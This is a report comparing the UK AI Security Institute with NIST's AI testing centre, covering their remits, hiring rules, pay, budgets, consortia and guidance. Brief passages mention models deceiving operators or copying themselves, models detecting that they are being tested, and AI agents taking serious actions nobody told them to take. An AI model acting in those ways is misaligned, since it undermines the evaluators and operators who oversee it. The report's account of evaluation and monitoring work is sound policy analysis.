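# Government Testing of Frontier AI: The UK AI Security Institute and NIST Compared

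## The two institutions and what is being compared

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most advanced AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement and standards laboratory in the US Department of Commerce, with a small centre that also tests AI models. Both governments wanted to know what new models could do without having to rely on the developers' claims. Britain hired technical staff to run tests. NIST mostly did what it had long done in other fields, which was to bring companies and researchers together, write voluntary guidance and sign agreements with partners. But each body also does some of the other's kind of work, which is partly why it is harder than this contrast suggests to tell which of their features produced more independent capacity to evaluate frontier AI.

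### Frontier models and how governments test them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most developers of these models keep them closed, which means they hold the parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A government can run an open-weight model on its own machines without asking the developer, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model, at least before release.

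An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, evaluators might ask a model to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) listed four areas for early evaluations in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper. The first was capabilities that could help a malicious person, for instance in hacking, chemistry or biology. The others were effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive human operators or copy itself.

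Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, or run a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses. DSIT planned to red-team whole AI systems with both automated and hand-written attacks, and to study single safeguard components more closely. Tests of capabilities and tests of safeguards can give very different results for the same model. A model may be able to give dangerous help while its safeguards block nearly every attempt to get it, and evaluators who see only the blocked attempts will learn little about what the model can do.

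Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to the public, while the developer can still fix a weakness or delay the release. Outside testers depend most on the developer at this stage, because nobody else has the model.

A test result shows what the evaluators managed to get out of a model, which may be less than the model can do. Better instructions, more attempts or better software tools can raise the same model's score. DSIT called this the evaluation-capability gap and made it a research topic for the institute. An evaluator with few skilled people and little computing power will therefore tend to underrate the models it tests. DSIT also said from the start that the institute would not designate any system as "safe".

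### The UK institute from taskforce to Cabinet Office

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November of that year, the government hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's successor.

DSIT argued that a state body was needed because only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, most of that work took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. It added that some tests needed secret knowledge about weapons and national security, which only governments held. DSIT therefore gave the institute three functions: to run evaluations, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.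 DSIT also made clear that the institute was not a regulator and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

Peter Kyle, the science secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others in his department. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a statement to Parliament, described these security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which DSIT included biased outputs and systemic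 discrimination among the planned evaluations. The remit became narrower in this respect, at least on paper, but Kyle widened it elsewhere by adding a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office and telling the institute to test models from any country, open or closed.

A larger change came on 22 July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) said the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gave the destination as the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two destinations are much the same, because this new body combines the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street with the core functions of the Cabinet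 Office.

Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned the Lords that a reorganisation of this sort takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. He asked for an assurance that the institute would keep its momentum. The minister, Ruth Anderson, confirmed where the institute would go and pointed out that the AI minister would now attend Cabinet.

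It is unclear whether the move has taken effect. The footer beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's two directors posted on 30 November, still placed the institute inside the science department, four months after Burnham abolished that department. But the institute's website is unreliable on this point. Its "About" page also lists an interim director from before the present two, and Jade Leung as chief technology officer, a full-time post she was due to leave at the end of September.

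The Cabinet Office's actions are better evidence. It announced Leung's next role in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and on 12 October it published a joint press release with the institute about new measures against AI risks. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported a letter in which ministers divided up the old department and assigned the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the letter, some of the department's staff were still waiting to learn where they would work. The Institute for Government, a think tank, also places responsibility for AI in the new office and the Cabinet Office. This evidence suggests that political responsibility had passed to the centre of government by early autumn 2026 and that nobody had updated the website. None of the announcements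 gives a completion date, and the transfer of staff and budgets may have taken longer.

### NIST and its testing centre

NIST develops measurement methods, reference materials and technical standards in fields from chemistry to computer security. It does not regulate, so companies follow its guidance because they find it useful or because a customer or another agency requires it. It usually follows the convening model, gathering outside experts and firms to agree on methods and voluntary guidance. A current example is its draft on how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

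The testing centre is newer and smaller than NIST itself. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside NIST. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute had dropped "safety" from its name four months earlier. NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would remain part of NIST and would be industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

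At an awards ceremony a week earlier, Lutnick had imagined a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?" and had added, "And we're not going to regulate it," as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The remark about regulation closely matches the British position. The idea of a place to ask whether a model is safe goes further than DSIT had been willing to go, since the UK institute had declined from the outset to call any model safe.

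In autumn 2026 the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term sounds like a change of subject, but the work is the same. The duties that SSTI, a US innovation policy group, and ETCentric reproduced in 2025 are still there in almost the same words, with "SI" where "AI" used to stand. The present list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, has six items:

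- develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
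- look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in);
- work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office on evaluation methods and on evaluations themselves;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and work for American dominance of international standards.

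Four of the six concern evaluation, which is a lot given NIST's reputation as a convenor. The last is commercial diplomacy, which is awkward because the officials who test American companies' models are also those companies' main contact in government and their advocate against foreign rules. The UK institute does not list commercial diplomacy among its functions, but it also works closely with the firms it tests and counts supporting their safety decisions as part of its job.

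### How far the two bodies overlap

The UK and US institutions both test AI models, so the US role is not limited to convening. Both have tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The US centre published an assessment of it, and the AI Security Institute included it in a study of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability.

The UK institute does a good deal of work through others. It has more than £15 million for research grants to outside teams and has signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose models it is meant to examine. It gives away Inspect, its evaluation software, for other researchers to use and extend. For weapons and cyber security, it draws on the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is also moving into standards work, traditionally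 NIST's area. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister promised the institute a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards (Narayan, 2026).

The remaining differences are in emphasis and scale. DSIT put evaluations first among the UK institute's functions and built an organisation of over a hundred technical staff around them. NIST puts guidelines and voluntary standards first among its centre's duties, and the centre is a small unit in a laboratory that mainly does other work. For most purposes, the fair comparison is therefore between the UK institute and the centre. NIST as a whole matters because the centre inherited its working practices, partners and lack of regulatory power.

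### Access by permission

Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model. Both rely on access that the developer grants voluntarily and can withdraw. In Britain, this is because the institute is a research organisation within a department. DSIT specified in 2023 that companies would share information with it "on a voluntary basis". In the United States, the centre's duties refer to voluntary agreements, and Lutnick's remark leaves little doubt that this is intentional.

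Pressure to change this grew during 2026. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter to the leaders of the US Senate. They called the companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward but "ultimately only voluntary", and asked for mandatory independent audits. These groups are campaigning for a law and have good reason to stress the weakness of the existing arrangement, but they are right that the commitments are not legally binding. The British government has moved cautiously. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to look at stronger legal protections, such as for reporting serious incidents and near misses and for protecting essential services like hospitals. The examples did not include a duty to submit models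 for testing.

### What independent evaluation capacity means

Independent evaluation capacity is a body's ability to test frontier models for itself. It has five parts: its own staff, its own tests and computing, access to models, freedom to choose what to test, and freedom to decide what to publish. A body can be strong in some and weak in others. For example, a body with excellent staff but no special access can test only what is already public. If it has generous access but no staff, it has to rely on the developer's own results.

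Independence here mainly means independence from developers, or what DSIT in 2023 called being "independent of commercial pressures". But both bodies still answer to politicians, who can change their names, priorities and place in government by announcement, and have done so.

"People" means employees who can design a test, run it and judge whether the result is believable. Contractors and academic partners add to these employees but cannot replace them, because somebody in the government still has to know whether the work is any good.

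Tests and computing belong together because a test is of little use without computers to run it. Some of the tests should be new to the developer, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, even by accident. Computing matters most for large open-weight models, which the tester must run itself, and for long tasks that need many attempts. The UK institute has priority access to the government's research supercomputers.

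Access to models varies in timing and depth. Several weeks with an early version are much more useful than a few days with the finished product, especially if the developer also supplies a copy with the safeguards removed. Neither government controls this access for closed models before release.

A developer can limit an institute's freedom to choose what to test by agreeing only to certain tests, and a minister can limit it by setting the agenda. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the UK institute to test models wherever they came from, which broadened its choice of models but was still an order. The American centre's duties focus on demonstrable risks and foreign adversaries. They do not mention loss of control, one of DSIT's four original priorities.

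Some limits on publishing test results are legitimate. A detailed finding about a pathogen or an unpatched software flaw could help an attacker, and companies have real trade secrets. But outsiders judging the two bodies cannot distinguish good reasons for withholding a result from bad ones. If a government tests a model and publishes nothing, the result may have been dangerous or uninteresting, the developer may have objected, or a minister may have been nervous about publishing.

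## Pay, hiring and budgets

Outsiders can check a testing body's staff and funds much more easily than its tests, because governments have to justify appointments, publish pay scales and ask a legislature for money. Britain clearly loosened its hiring rules for the UK institute, but it did not outbid anyone on pay. The institute's usual pay ceiling is within a few hundred dollars of the top of the ordinary US federal scale. The two governments differ far more in how many posts they fund than in what they pay.

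### Hiring outside open competition

Posts in the British civil service normally go to whoever wins a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, a regulator, enforces that rule and can grant exceptions to it. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows an exception when the needs of the civil service justify it or when the appointment is part of a government employment scheme.

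The institute asked the Civil Service Commission for help in 2024. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the specialists the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission accepted this and designed a pilot with the institute, based on what it calls class approvals.

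Without a class approval, a department that wants to fill a senior post by exception must first get the Commission's agreement to that particular appointment. Under a class approval, the Commission sets conditions before there is a candidate. For the institute, these cover the type of role and how it recruits, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute can then recruit someone without going back to the Commission. The department reports the details of each appointee at regular intervals, and the Commission checks that the institute kept to the conditions. The Commission allowed only a small number of appointments at first. It expanded the pilot as the institute's reporting improved, raised DSIT's overall allowance of exceptions, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

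The Civil Service Commission also publishes the more senior appointments by name every six months. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025 lists 15 people at the institute, including the heads of testing and alignment, several software and research engineers, a senior research scientist and the chief information security officer. All 15 have temporary appointments of 24 months. The other 18 entries, all from other bodies, are secondments, mostly of lawyers lent to the competition regulator.

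The government was prepared to stretch its grades for technical staff. The institute has used Pay Band 2, normally the grade of a civil service director (a senior manager two rungs below the head of a department), for people whose job title is "Research Engineer".

However, the list doesn't reliably show the total number of exceptions, because it leaves out everyone below Pay Band 2 and anyone whose name the Commission withheld for confidentiality. Six of the institute's 15 entries are also dated late October, after the period given in its title. The share of technical staff who joined without an open competition could be anywhere from modest to nearly all.

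The people whom DSIT reported in April 2025, including the head of testing, will reach the 24-month limit in spring 2027 if they started at about that time. The institute will then have to replace them or find another basis for keeping them. Short terms probably help with recruitment, since some researchers who would never consider a career in government may accept two years there. But they also require the institute to hire continually. When staff leave, the institute keeps its software and library of tests but loses much of their knowledge about how to get the most out of a model.

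The government uses the special arrangements mainly to recruit engineers and scientists, and it used the ordinary route to hire the AI Security Institute's director. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, described an open competition under the usual civil service nationality rules, with an expected stay of at least three years. Shortlisted candidates faced a take-home task, an informal public-style interview called a fireside chat, a session with staff and a final panel.

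### Interviews, nationality and vetting

The AI Security Institute still puts technical applicants through a fairly long process. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists a CV and a short written statement, followed by one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership. Those three to six assessments and interviews would be hard to fit into the single week that the Commission described as normal in industry. Class approvals removed one source of delay, but neither the Commission nor the institute gives an average time to hire in these accounts, so it is unclear how fast the whole process has become.

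The institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while applicants for other roles must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The leader of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American.

Security vetting partly limits that openness. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten or more. Not every role needs clearance, but a newly arrived biologist or hacking specialist may have to wait years before working with the most secret material.

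### What the institute pays

Technical staff at the institute receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay, and it lets the institute pay engineers more than the base salary for their grade.

The distinction does affect the pension, because the institute contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance. For a hypothetical engineer with a base of £65,000 and an allowance of £40,000, the employer's contribution would be about £18,800, compared with about £30,400 if the whole £105,000 were base salary. Comparisons that apply 28.97% to the full package overstate what technical staff receive. The director's advertised starting salary of £100,000 was all base, so the contribution was £28,970.

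According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from May, everyone except senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). That figure presumably includes the allowance. The director's pay range went up to £162,500.

This is good pay for a British civil servant, but less than industry pays. The Times reported that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some described their time in government as a "tour of duty". Even a $2 million package is about ten times the institute's usual maximum. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Other recruits who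 own shares in companies they would test could face a similar choice.

These stories come from people who accepted the job. They show that the institute can attract some very strong candidates on government pay, but there is no count of the people who turned the job down at £145,000.

### Federal pay and borrowed staff

The US government pays most of its professional staff on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each, with an addition for expensive areas. The top salary, at GS-15 step 10, was $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that published a detailed estimate in 2026 of what the US testing centre needs.

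IFP treated $195,200 as the midpoint for the centre's technical employees, so it expected many of them to earn more than the ordinary scale allows. US law lets NIST create scientific and senior-level posts, known as ST and SL, with pay above GS-15. NIST can also use the excepted service, a category of federal jobs outside the usual competitive hiring rules, which has a similar purpose to the British exception under section 12. IFP thought the centre would need these routes for senior researchers and team leaders.

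The centre can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can take staff on temporary assignment from universities, state governments and some non-profit bodies. Another federal agency can also lend an employee on a "detail", and if the detail is non-reimbursable, the lending agency keeps paying the salary. Borrowed staff help a small office because they cost it little and bring specialist knowledge, for instance of weapons or intelligence, but they have another employer to return to. IFP described such arrangements as piecemeal and doubted that they could sustain even a limited version of the centre.

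### How much the pay ceiling explains

At the exchange rate the Times used, the most an ordinary UK technical employee can earn is about $200 a year less than the top of the General Schedule in Washington. The gap is this small partly by luck, since a slight movement in the pound would change it and the American figure is a year older. The comparison also leaves out pensions and health insurance. Even so, much higher salaries can't explain how Britain built a larger team, because the US centre can pay about the same without special permission and more with it.

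The two institutions recruit in different labour markets. Technical pay is generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so £145,000 is probably closer to what a London researcher could earn elsewhere than $195,000 is for a researcher in California. The London institute is also near Google DeepMind's headquarters. To hire from the leading US companies, the American centre has to persuade most recruits to take a larger pay cut and, often, to move across the country. This may explain much of any difficulty the centre has had in recruiting, but none of the figures here measures the effect.

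Britain may also have benefited from faster hiring. The class approvals gave the institute a process it could reuse for each engineer, and the Commission's chief executive credited the result to early cooperation. US law allows similar flexibility through the excepted service. Without hiring times for both bodies, though, it is hard to say whether the British arrangement was faster or only better publicised.

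The number of funded posts is a stronger explanation than pay or hiring speed, because neither helps an office with no vacancies. The British government gave the institute money for a large technical team. IFP's cost figures imply that the US centre's budget has been enough for a few dozen people.

### Departures and staff numbers

The institute has already lost some of the scientists who gave it credibility. Its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, a professor, as a former research director, without dates or reasons. The director and chief technology officer have also changed. Of the four executives on the institute's outdated "About" page, only Chris Summerfield, the research director, still holds the post listed there, assuming the page is still right about him.

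That is heavy turnover in the leadership, though the previous director, Adam Beaumont, was only an interim and Jade Leung stayed on as vice-chair. It is weak evidence of turnover among engineers and researchers. Their 24-month terms are a stronger sign, because they make departures likely even if everyone enjoys the work.

In the best-known departure from the American centre, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. But the centre has kept at least one very prominent scientist, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, listed him as the centre's head of AI safety and described its technical staff as widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington. Federal pay has evidently not prevented the centre from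 hiring good people, though it may have limited how many it could hire.

The UK institute had approximately 200 staff in June 2026, according to the director's advertisement. Over 100 of them were technical staff, a figure that DSIT (2026) also gave in its annual report that July. The other 100 or so worked on policy, operations, delivery and national security. The Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which looks like a count of the technical team alone.

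The best available figure for the US centre's headcount is Transformer's report that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff. That implies the centre had fewer than 67 people if the comparison covers all 200 at the UK institute, or somewhere in the low thirties or below if it covers only the technical team. The centre's budget fits the lower figure better, unless other agencies were lending it many people.

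### Britain's budget

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, about $89 million at the exchange rate used for the salaries. That is almost six times the US centre's $15 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The ratio is consistent with Transformer's comparison.

In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, the government promised an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put the sum at $161 million, more than ten times the US centre's budget for 2026.

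The Treasury's announcement did not say what period the £120 million covers. Added to the institute's £66 million a year, it would bring the annual budget to £186 million if it all came in one year, £106 million if spread evenly over three years, or £96 million over four. A multi-year period seems more likely, as governments usually announce totals and a body of 200 people would struggle to spend nearly three times its budget in one year. Until the Treasury publishes a yearly breakdown, £66 million is the safest annual figure to use.

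The £360 million that the Times reported in May is also a total with no stated period. It cannot include the £120 million that the government announced five months later, in October. At £66 million a year, £360 million would last about five and a half years, so it must cover several years, perhaps both past and future. It may combine the taskforce's original £100 million with four years at £66 million, which comes to £364 million, though the match may be a coincidence. If the £120 million is entirely new, the commitments add up to £480 million. Neither total is comparable to an American annual budget.

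The same Treasury package included £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for its laboratory. Neither sum belongs to the institute.

### The US centre's budget

The US centre had $15 million for fiscal 2026. Congress provided up to $10 million. The other $5 million was half of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The Times reported about $10 million for the centre because it counted only the money from Congress.

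Most of NIST's spending on AI evidently goes to work outside the centre. Federal Budget IQ reported that in the 2026 budget agreement Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, as well as up to $10 million for the centre.

President Trump's fiscal 2027 request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation to NIST's advisers in June. IFP put the request at $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion, and the difference may be rounding. The extra money would pay for tests of commercial models, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of Chinese models. But the administration wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole, which include the centre, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

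Congress has been less generous to the centre. In its report on the bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million and told NIST to use part of it for grants on the security of AI chips and ways to verify their location. The figure looks like a continuation of the 2026 budget, but the grants would leave less of it for testing. The committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026).

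The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version six months later, on 12 November. Its summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields this would support, but gives no separate amount for the centre.

Fiscal 2027 has begun, and a temporary law is funding the centre. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) announced on 2 September that agencies would have funding until 11 December. Until then, most programmes continue at their 2026 funding levels, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that the two chambers of Congress had still not agreed by 19 November, so they needed to pass either a full-year law or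 another extension.

The temporary law extends 2026 funding levels, which covers the centre's $10 million appropriation, but the loan was for 2025 and 2026. The law also keeps the Technology Modernization Fund open until 11 December, but that does not in itself give the centre another loan. Unless the centre has money left over or NIST has found some elsewhere, it may have less to spend in late 2026 than it had in the summer. It would also be hard to offer permanent jobs based on an increase that Congress has not passed.

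IFP estimated that NIST's leaders can decide how to use about 70% of the account that funds its laboratories. Moving 2% of the laboratory money for 2026 would have given the centre almost $17 million more, enough to double its budget. That money would have come from NIST's other laboratories, which were already facing cuts.

### What a testing centre costs

IFP based its estimate on the cost of a single post. It multiplied the $195,200 salary by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs, then rounded the result to $350,000 a year. The multiplier comes from NIST's own ratio of internal operating costs to salaries. IFP applied the $350,000 to every employee, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists.

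It then estimated how many people the centre would need for the tasks that the Trump administration had given it. For a fully equipped centre, IFP arrived at:

- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government;
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards;
- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the evaluations;
- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry.

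These come to $52 million, or about 149 posts. IFP added one support employee for every six to ten technical employees, and 10% for other overheads. It then added 10% to that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. These steps give a total of $74 million to $79 million. IFP's published total is "up to $84M", so its spreadsheet presumably includes further leadership or support costs.

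IFP also estimated that a limited centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, and write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies and would do less joint research and outreach. The president's request of $27 million or $28 million is therefore close to what IFP considers the minimum for a useful centre.

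At the same cost of $350,000 per post, the existing $15 million budget pays for at most about 43 posts, with nothing left for computing or contracts. If the centre follows IFP's proportions for overheads, contracts and computing, these add 30 cents to every dollar of staff costs, and the number falls to 33. The table applies this calculation to the other budgets. All post numbers are rounded and include support staff.

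| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Posts if all the money goes on staff | Posts after other costs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation without the loan | 29 | 22 |
| $15 million | 2026 total, and the House maximum for 2027 | 43 | 33 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 74 | 57 |
| $28 million | President's request for 2027 | 80 | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 240 | 185 |

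IFP's equipped centre would have about 185 people and $84 million, close to the UK institute's 200 or so people and $89 million. The similarity offers some reassurance that IFP's plan is not implausibly cheap or lavish. But IFP used the UK institute's staffing as one of its benchmarks, so the similarity is not independent evidence that either body is the right size.

IFP wants Congress to spend more on the centre, but one of its comparisons overstates the case. It calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. The arithmetic may be right, but testing a model does not cost more when the government doing it is larger. The $84 million estimate is much more useful because it is based on the work to be done.

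The estimate may be too low in one respect. IFP assumed that most evaluations would run for many years before needing major changes, which would free their builders for other jobs. But models have been improving so quickly that a test can become too easy long before then. A centre that has to keep writing harder tests would need to retain those builders, and might need more.

### What staff and money leave out

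Budgets also leave out resources that other organisations fund. The UK institute, for example, has priority access to supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares them with other researchers, but even a small portion could be worth a lot compared with its £66 million budget. By comparison, IFP's 8% allowance for computing would give a fully equipped US centre between $5 million and $6 million a year. The gap in testing resources may therefore be wider than the gap in budgets.

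The UK institute also funds outside research, which does not add to its own staff. Through its Alignment Project, it has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams around the world. That equals about 40% of a year's budget, although the awards may run for several years and other funders may have contributed. In the United States, the centre can use experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from the energy and homeland security departments without employing them, and IFP reduced its staffing estimate to allow for this.

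Headcount is also an imprecise measure of skill. Three excellent researchers may find a weakness that 30 average ones would miss, and Transformer's account of the centre suggests that it has some excellent researchers. But a small team cannot easily do many things at once. Testing a major model's hacking and biology capabilities and its safeguards before release can occupy several specialists, and developers do not schedule releases to fit a government's staffing.

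A larger budget does not oblige developers to cooperate. Despite its money and staff, the UK institute does not receive information about how companies train their leading models, according to the Times.

Given these limits, staff and money are best read as a ceiling on how much testing a body can do by itself. The US centre's ceiling was low in fiscal 2026. Its 33 posts, divided evenly among its six duties, would come to five or six per duty.

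## How NIST works through consortia, guidance and partners

The US centre had six duties and money for about 33 posts, so it needed outside help, which NIST has a long-established way of getting. According to the NIST fact sheet *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the agency's AI work "relies heavily on extensive engagement" with industry, universities, other agencies and the public. NIST collects comments on draft guidance, runs a consortium of more than 280 organisations, and signs separate agreements with developers, research groups and government bodies. The agreements provide most of the outside help the centre uses to test frontier models, while the guidance and the consortium have been useful mainly in other ways.

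### The case for convening

NIST cannot compel companies to cooperate, so defenders of convening first emphasize trust. They argue that a developer is more likely to share a model or discuss its weaknesses with a government body that does not regulate it and that listens before publishing. SIIA, a software industry association and consortium member, made a similar argument in December 2024 when it asked Congress to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, partly to "maintain strong relationships with U.S. firms".

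Convening also gives NIST access to a lot of expertise at little public cost. NIST asks members, on its application page for the consortium, to contribute technical experts, data, models, products and rooms for workshops. One consortium workshop in May 2025 drew 157 people, several times the centre's likely headcount. They included independent evaluators, academics, and staff from companies that rent out computing power and from companies that build products on other firms' models. The centre could not have hired people with that range of experience on its budget.

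Methods are more useful when many organisations share them, because nobody can compare results if every developer, auditor and agency measures hacking ability in its own way. People are also more willing to adopt a method they helped to write. A test result matters much less once a better model appears, but advice on how to design a test or handle an incident may still apply. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) draws on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST wrote for computer systems of all kinds. NIST's centre wrote the ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for organisations whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take.

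I find no reason to dismiss any of this, though the industry's support is less disinterested than NIST has suggested.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* quotes Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, praising members at the meeting for "selflessly working with one another and with the government". SIIA's reasons were more self-interested, as it also wanted federal action to pre-empt state laws that might bring "onerous regulations and liability risk". A company may support NIST's guidance because it is good or because it is voluntary, and readers can't tell which from a membership list.

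### How NIST writes a guidance document

The AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is the best-known product of this approach. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The law firm Wiley traced the early steps in *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. The whole process went as follows:

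1. In late July 2021, NIST published a request for information, a set of questions that anyone could answer. It later extended the deadline to 15 September.
2. From 19 to 21 October, it held a public workshop.
3. On 13 December, it released a concept paper that drew on the answers and the workshop, and asked for comments on the planned approach.
4. On 17 March 2022, it published a first full draft, which it discussed at another workshop. Comments were due by 29 April.
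5. On 18 August, it published a second draft and asked for comments again.
6. In January 2023, it published version 1.0.

NIST promised a "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative process" in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), the notice that extended the first comment deadline. It kept that promise by inviting comments four times in about 18 months. Outsiders could also suggest changes to the text itself, and Avanade, a technology consultancy, sent back a marked-up copy of the second draft.

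The finished framework advises organisations to assign responsibility for their AI systems, work out what could go wrong, measure those risks and act on them. It has no test questions or pass marks, and NIST did not need access to anyone's model to write it. An evaluator can use it to decide what to measure but still has to find or build the test.

The framework, which took 18 months of consultation, has outlasted several generations of models, but it is more vulnerable to political change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The following March, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work in a presentation to its advisers.

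### The centre's own guidance

The centre publishes more specialised documents in a numbered series. AI 800-4, from March 2026, is about monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier tests are not enough because a model can respond differently to the same input, real use is more varied than a laboratory test, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

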